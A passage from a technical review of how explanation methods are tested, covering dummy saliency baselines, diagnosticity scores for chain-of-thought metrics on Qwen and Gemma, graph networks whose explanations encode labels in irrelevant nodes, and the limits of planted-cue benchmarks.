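| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 71 | 70 | 0.58 |

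On all three networks, Integrated Gradients did far better at selecting parts and worse at ranking them, although the difference in ranking on ResNet-50 is too small to mean much. Unfamiliar inputs probably didn't cause this, because the networks had trained on incomplete birds. A map can identify a set of parts that is enough for the prediction and still give almost no correct information about which of them matters most. The benchmark's threshold for "important" is also set to balance its selection scores, which helps a method on the selection tests but not on the ranking.

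Hesse and colleagues found weak rankings for every method. They suggest that the methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or that an attribution map is too simple a description of the network.

Redundancy may also be a cause. The 50 species are a random sample from 2,592 possible combinations, so few of them differ in only one part. By a simple estimate, 86 to 96% of the birds would still match only one species after losing a single part, depending on the part. Ranking parts by how far the class score falls may therefore mean little, because the network could usually classify a bird without any one of them.

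### Maps made without the model

A simpler test uses dummy maps, like the noise and edge-detector baselines described earlier, and needs no special model. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added three dummy maps to nine real attribution methods: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the image. They ranked all 12 with 14 metrics, using 2,000 ImageNet photos with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

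| Type of metric | Result with the dummy maps |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness (6 metrics) | None ranked all three dummies low in every setting |
| Robustness to small changes in the image (3) | Two behaved as expected; one ranked the edge detector among the best |
| Response to a change of network weights or class (2) | Both ranked the edge detector and the blob low, but random values could score well |
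| Simplicity of the map (3) | All ranked the blob low, as expected |

The faithfulness metrics, which include deletion, did worst. Deletion ranked random maps well with ResNet-50. Another metric, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as pixels are added back, ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

The other types of metric behaved as expected, but that doesn't make them a substitute. The two robustness metrics correctly gave the blob an excellent rank, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable even if it is uninformative.

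Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable faithfulness metric to rank all three dummies low. This is fair for random values but a little strict for the blob, which often covers the main object by chance.

### True and false explanations of the same answer

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests metrics for the explanations that language models write, not for saliency maps. It builds on diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for attribution methods. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false explanation, in which a metric scores the true one higher. Chan and colleagues used random attribution scores as the false explanations, but for written explanations, random text is too obviously wrong to be a useful test.

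Zaman and Srivastava make two copies of a model, editing one to treat Berlin as the capital of France and the other to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is true only of the first copy.

The table shows the diagnosticity of five metrics for chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Four of them alter the reasoning, by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, adding mistakes or rewording it, and measure the effect on the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

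| Metric | Checking facts | Counting objects | Reasoning in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Rewording | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

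Random guessing would score 0.5. Replacing the reasoning with dots looks excellent as a metric for facts on Qwen, but on Gemma it gave the true explanation the higher score in only 28% of pairs. Rewording was the most reliable metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, including a fourth task on analogies, but never by more than 0.109, and only five of the eight results were statistically significant. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning, though that task had only 200 examples.

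The highest score, 0.939 for CC-SHAP on Gemma, came from the analogy task, but it is poor evidence. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether the edited model found the supposedly true explanation more probable than the false one. It did so almost every time on facts but less than half the time on analogies, so the "true" and "false" labels for analogies are doubtful.

Metrics with only a few possible scores did far worse. The Counterfactual Test, which checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word, scored exactly 0 everywhere. Because a tie counts as a failure here, a metric can score 0 without always favouring the false explanation. The two prepared explanations probably never mentioned the random inserted word, so they would have tied every time. Counting a tie as half a success would be fairer to such metrics, but a metric that always ties still doesn't help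 in choosing between explanations.

### Explanations that hide the evidence in graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In some graph networks, one part selects a few nodes as the explanation, and another part predicts the label from those nodes. Because the selector is learned, it can encode the label in its choice of nodes.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The selector can count the colours, then show the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The prediction is then always right, even though the explanation never includes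 a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five published designs, an explanation of this kind can reach the best possible training result, so training does not rule it out.

They then deliberately trained three designs to do this on four datasets. The chosen explanations included background pixels for handwritten digits and punctuation for sentences. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points compared with normal training, and sometimes rose.

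This gave them many explanations known to be false. They altered each graph up to 50 times, as each metric requires. For the metrics that test sufficiency, they rejected the explanation if any alteration changed the prediction. For the metric that removes the explanation, they rejected it if the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over the three designs.

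| What the metric changes | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything except the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Removes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Removes random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Keeps the explanation and varying parts of the rest (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

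The paper proposes its own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). Suppose a graph has five red and three blue nodes, so the prediction is negative, and the explanation is the green node. If the evaluator removes everything except the green node, no red or blue nodes remain, so the prediction stays negative and the explanation passes. If the evaluator removes only three red nodes, the prediction becomes positive although the green node is still there. EST tries many partial removals, so it is more likely to find one that exposes the false explanation.

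EST still missed about half of the false explanations on two datasets. More attempts raised its rejection rate to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve. A metric that rejected everything would score 100%, so Azzolin and colleagues also tested explanations that contained all the relevant information. EST correctly accepted them, but the metric that swaps in part of another graph wrongly rejected them, which makes its 99% score on digits and molecules less impressive.

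False explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation. One design classified 86.8% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels. Another classified 82.5% of sentences correctly while highlighting punctuation and common words such as "the". On those sentences, EST rejected 49.5% of the explanations, and a test that removes random edges rejected only 14.4%. The networks were tuned to give small explanations, so these results do not show how often the problem occurs under ordinary settings.

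EST has the weakness that Fake-CAM exploited. On the sentences, a third design returned the whole graph as each explanation, and EST rejected none of them. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST cannot detect irrelevant nodes when the relevant ones are present.

Metrics can also give correct explanations low scores. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, a minimal set of nodes that determines the class gets a faithfulness score of zero. The score is a harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so an explanation that marks only one of two redundant features gets zero, however sufficient it is.

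Random explanations are a useful control here too. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that, for the network with the best faithfulness score on a set of molecules, random explanations scored just as well. The score came from how the network responds to altered graphs rather than from which nodes it selected.

### Limits of planted evidence

A planted cue may not be the only one the model uses. If a network recognises sunglasses by both the white circle and the frames, a map that marks the frames is not wrong. A network with a trojan may respond to only one corner of the trigger, and a map that accurately marks that corner then loses points for leaving out the rest. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by testing combinations of objects, which is practical with three objects but not with a natural photo. The internal checks that Zhang and McMillan used do not need a planted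 cue, but they also have no known answer.

A method's results on simple cues may also not predict its results on natural ones. Kim and colleagues argue that their benchmark gives a rough upper limit on how well a method would do in practice. When they replaced the black background with photos of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell well short of the threshold, even under the simple rules. But the limit may not hold for methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and RISE. Hesse and colleagues suspect that these did poorly partly because the birds' parts are small, and these methods might do better on a photo where the object fills the frame. A failure on synthetic images is good evidence that a method can fail, but methods may rank differently on photos.

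Designers can game a well-known benchmark of this kind too. A designer who knew that the cue was always a white circle could write a method that marks white circles without running the model. The seven rules of Kim and colleagues make this trick harder, because the same image needs different maps under different rules. A designer could still adjust a method's smoothing to suit boxes of 4 and 10 pixels. Evaluators can generate new shapes and rules after the designer has submitted the method. They can also include models that ignore the planted cue, for which a map that marks the cue is wrong.
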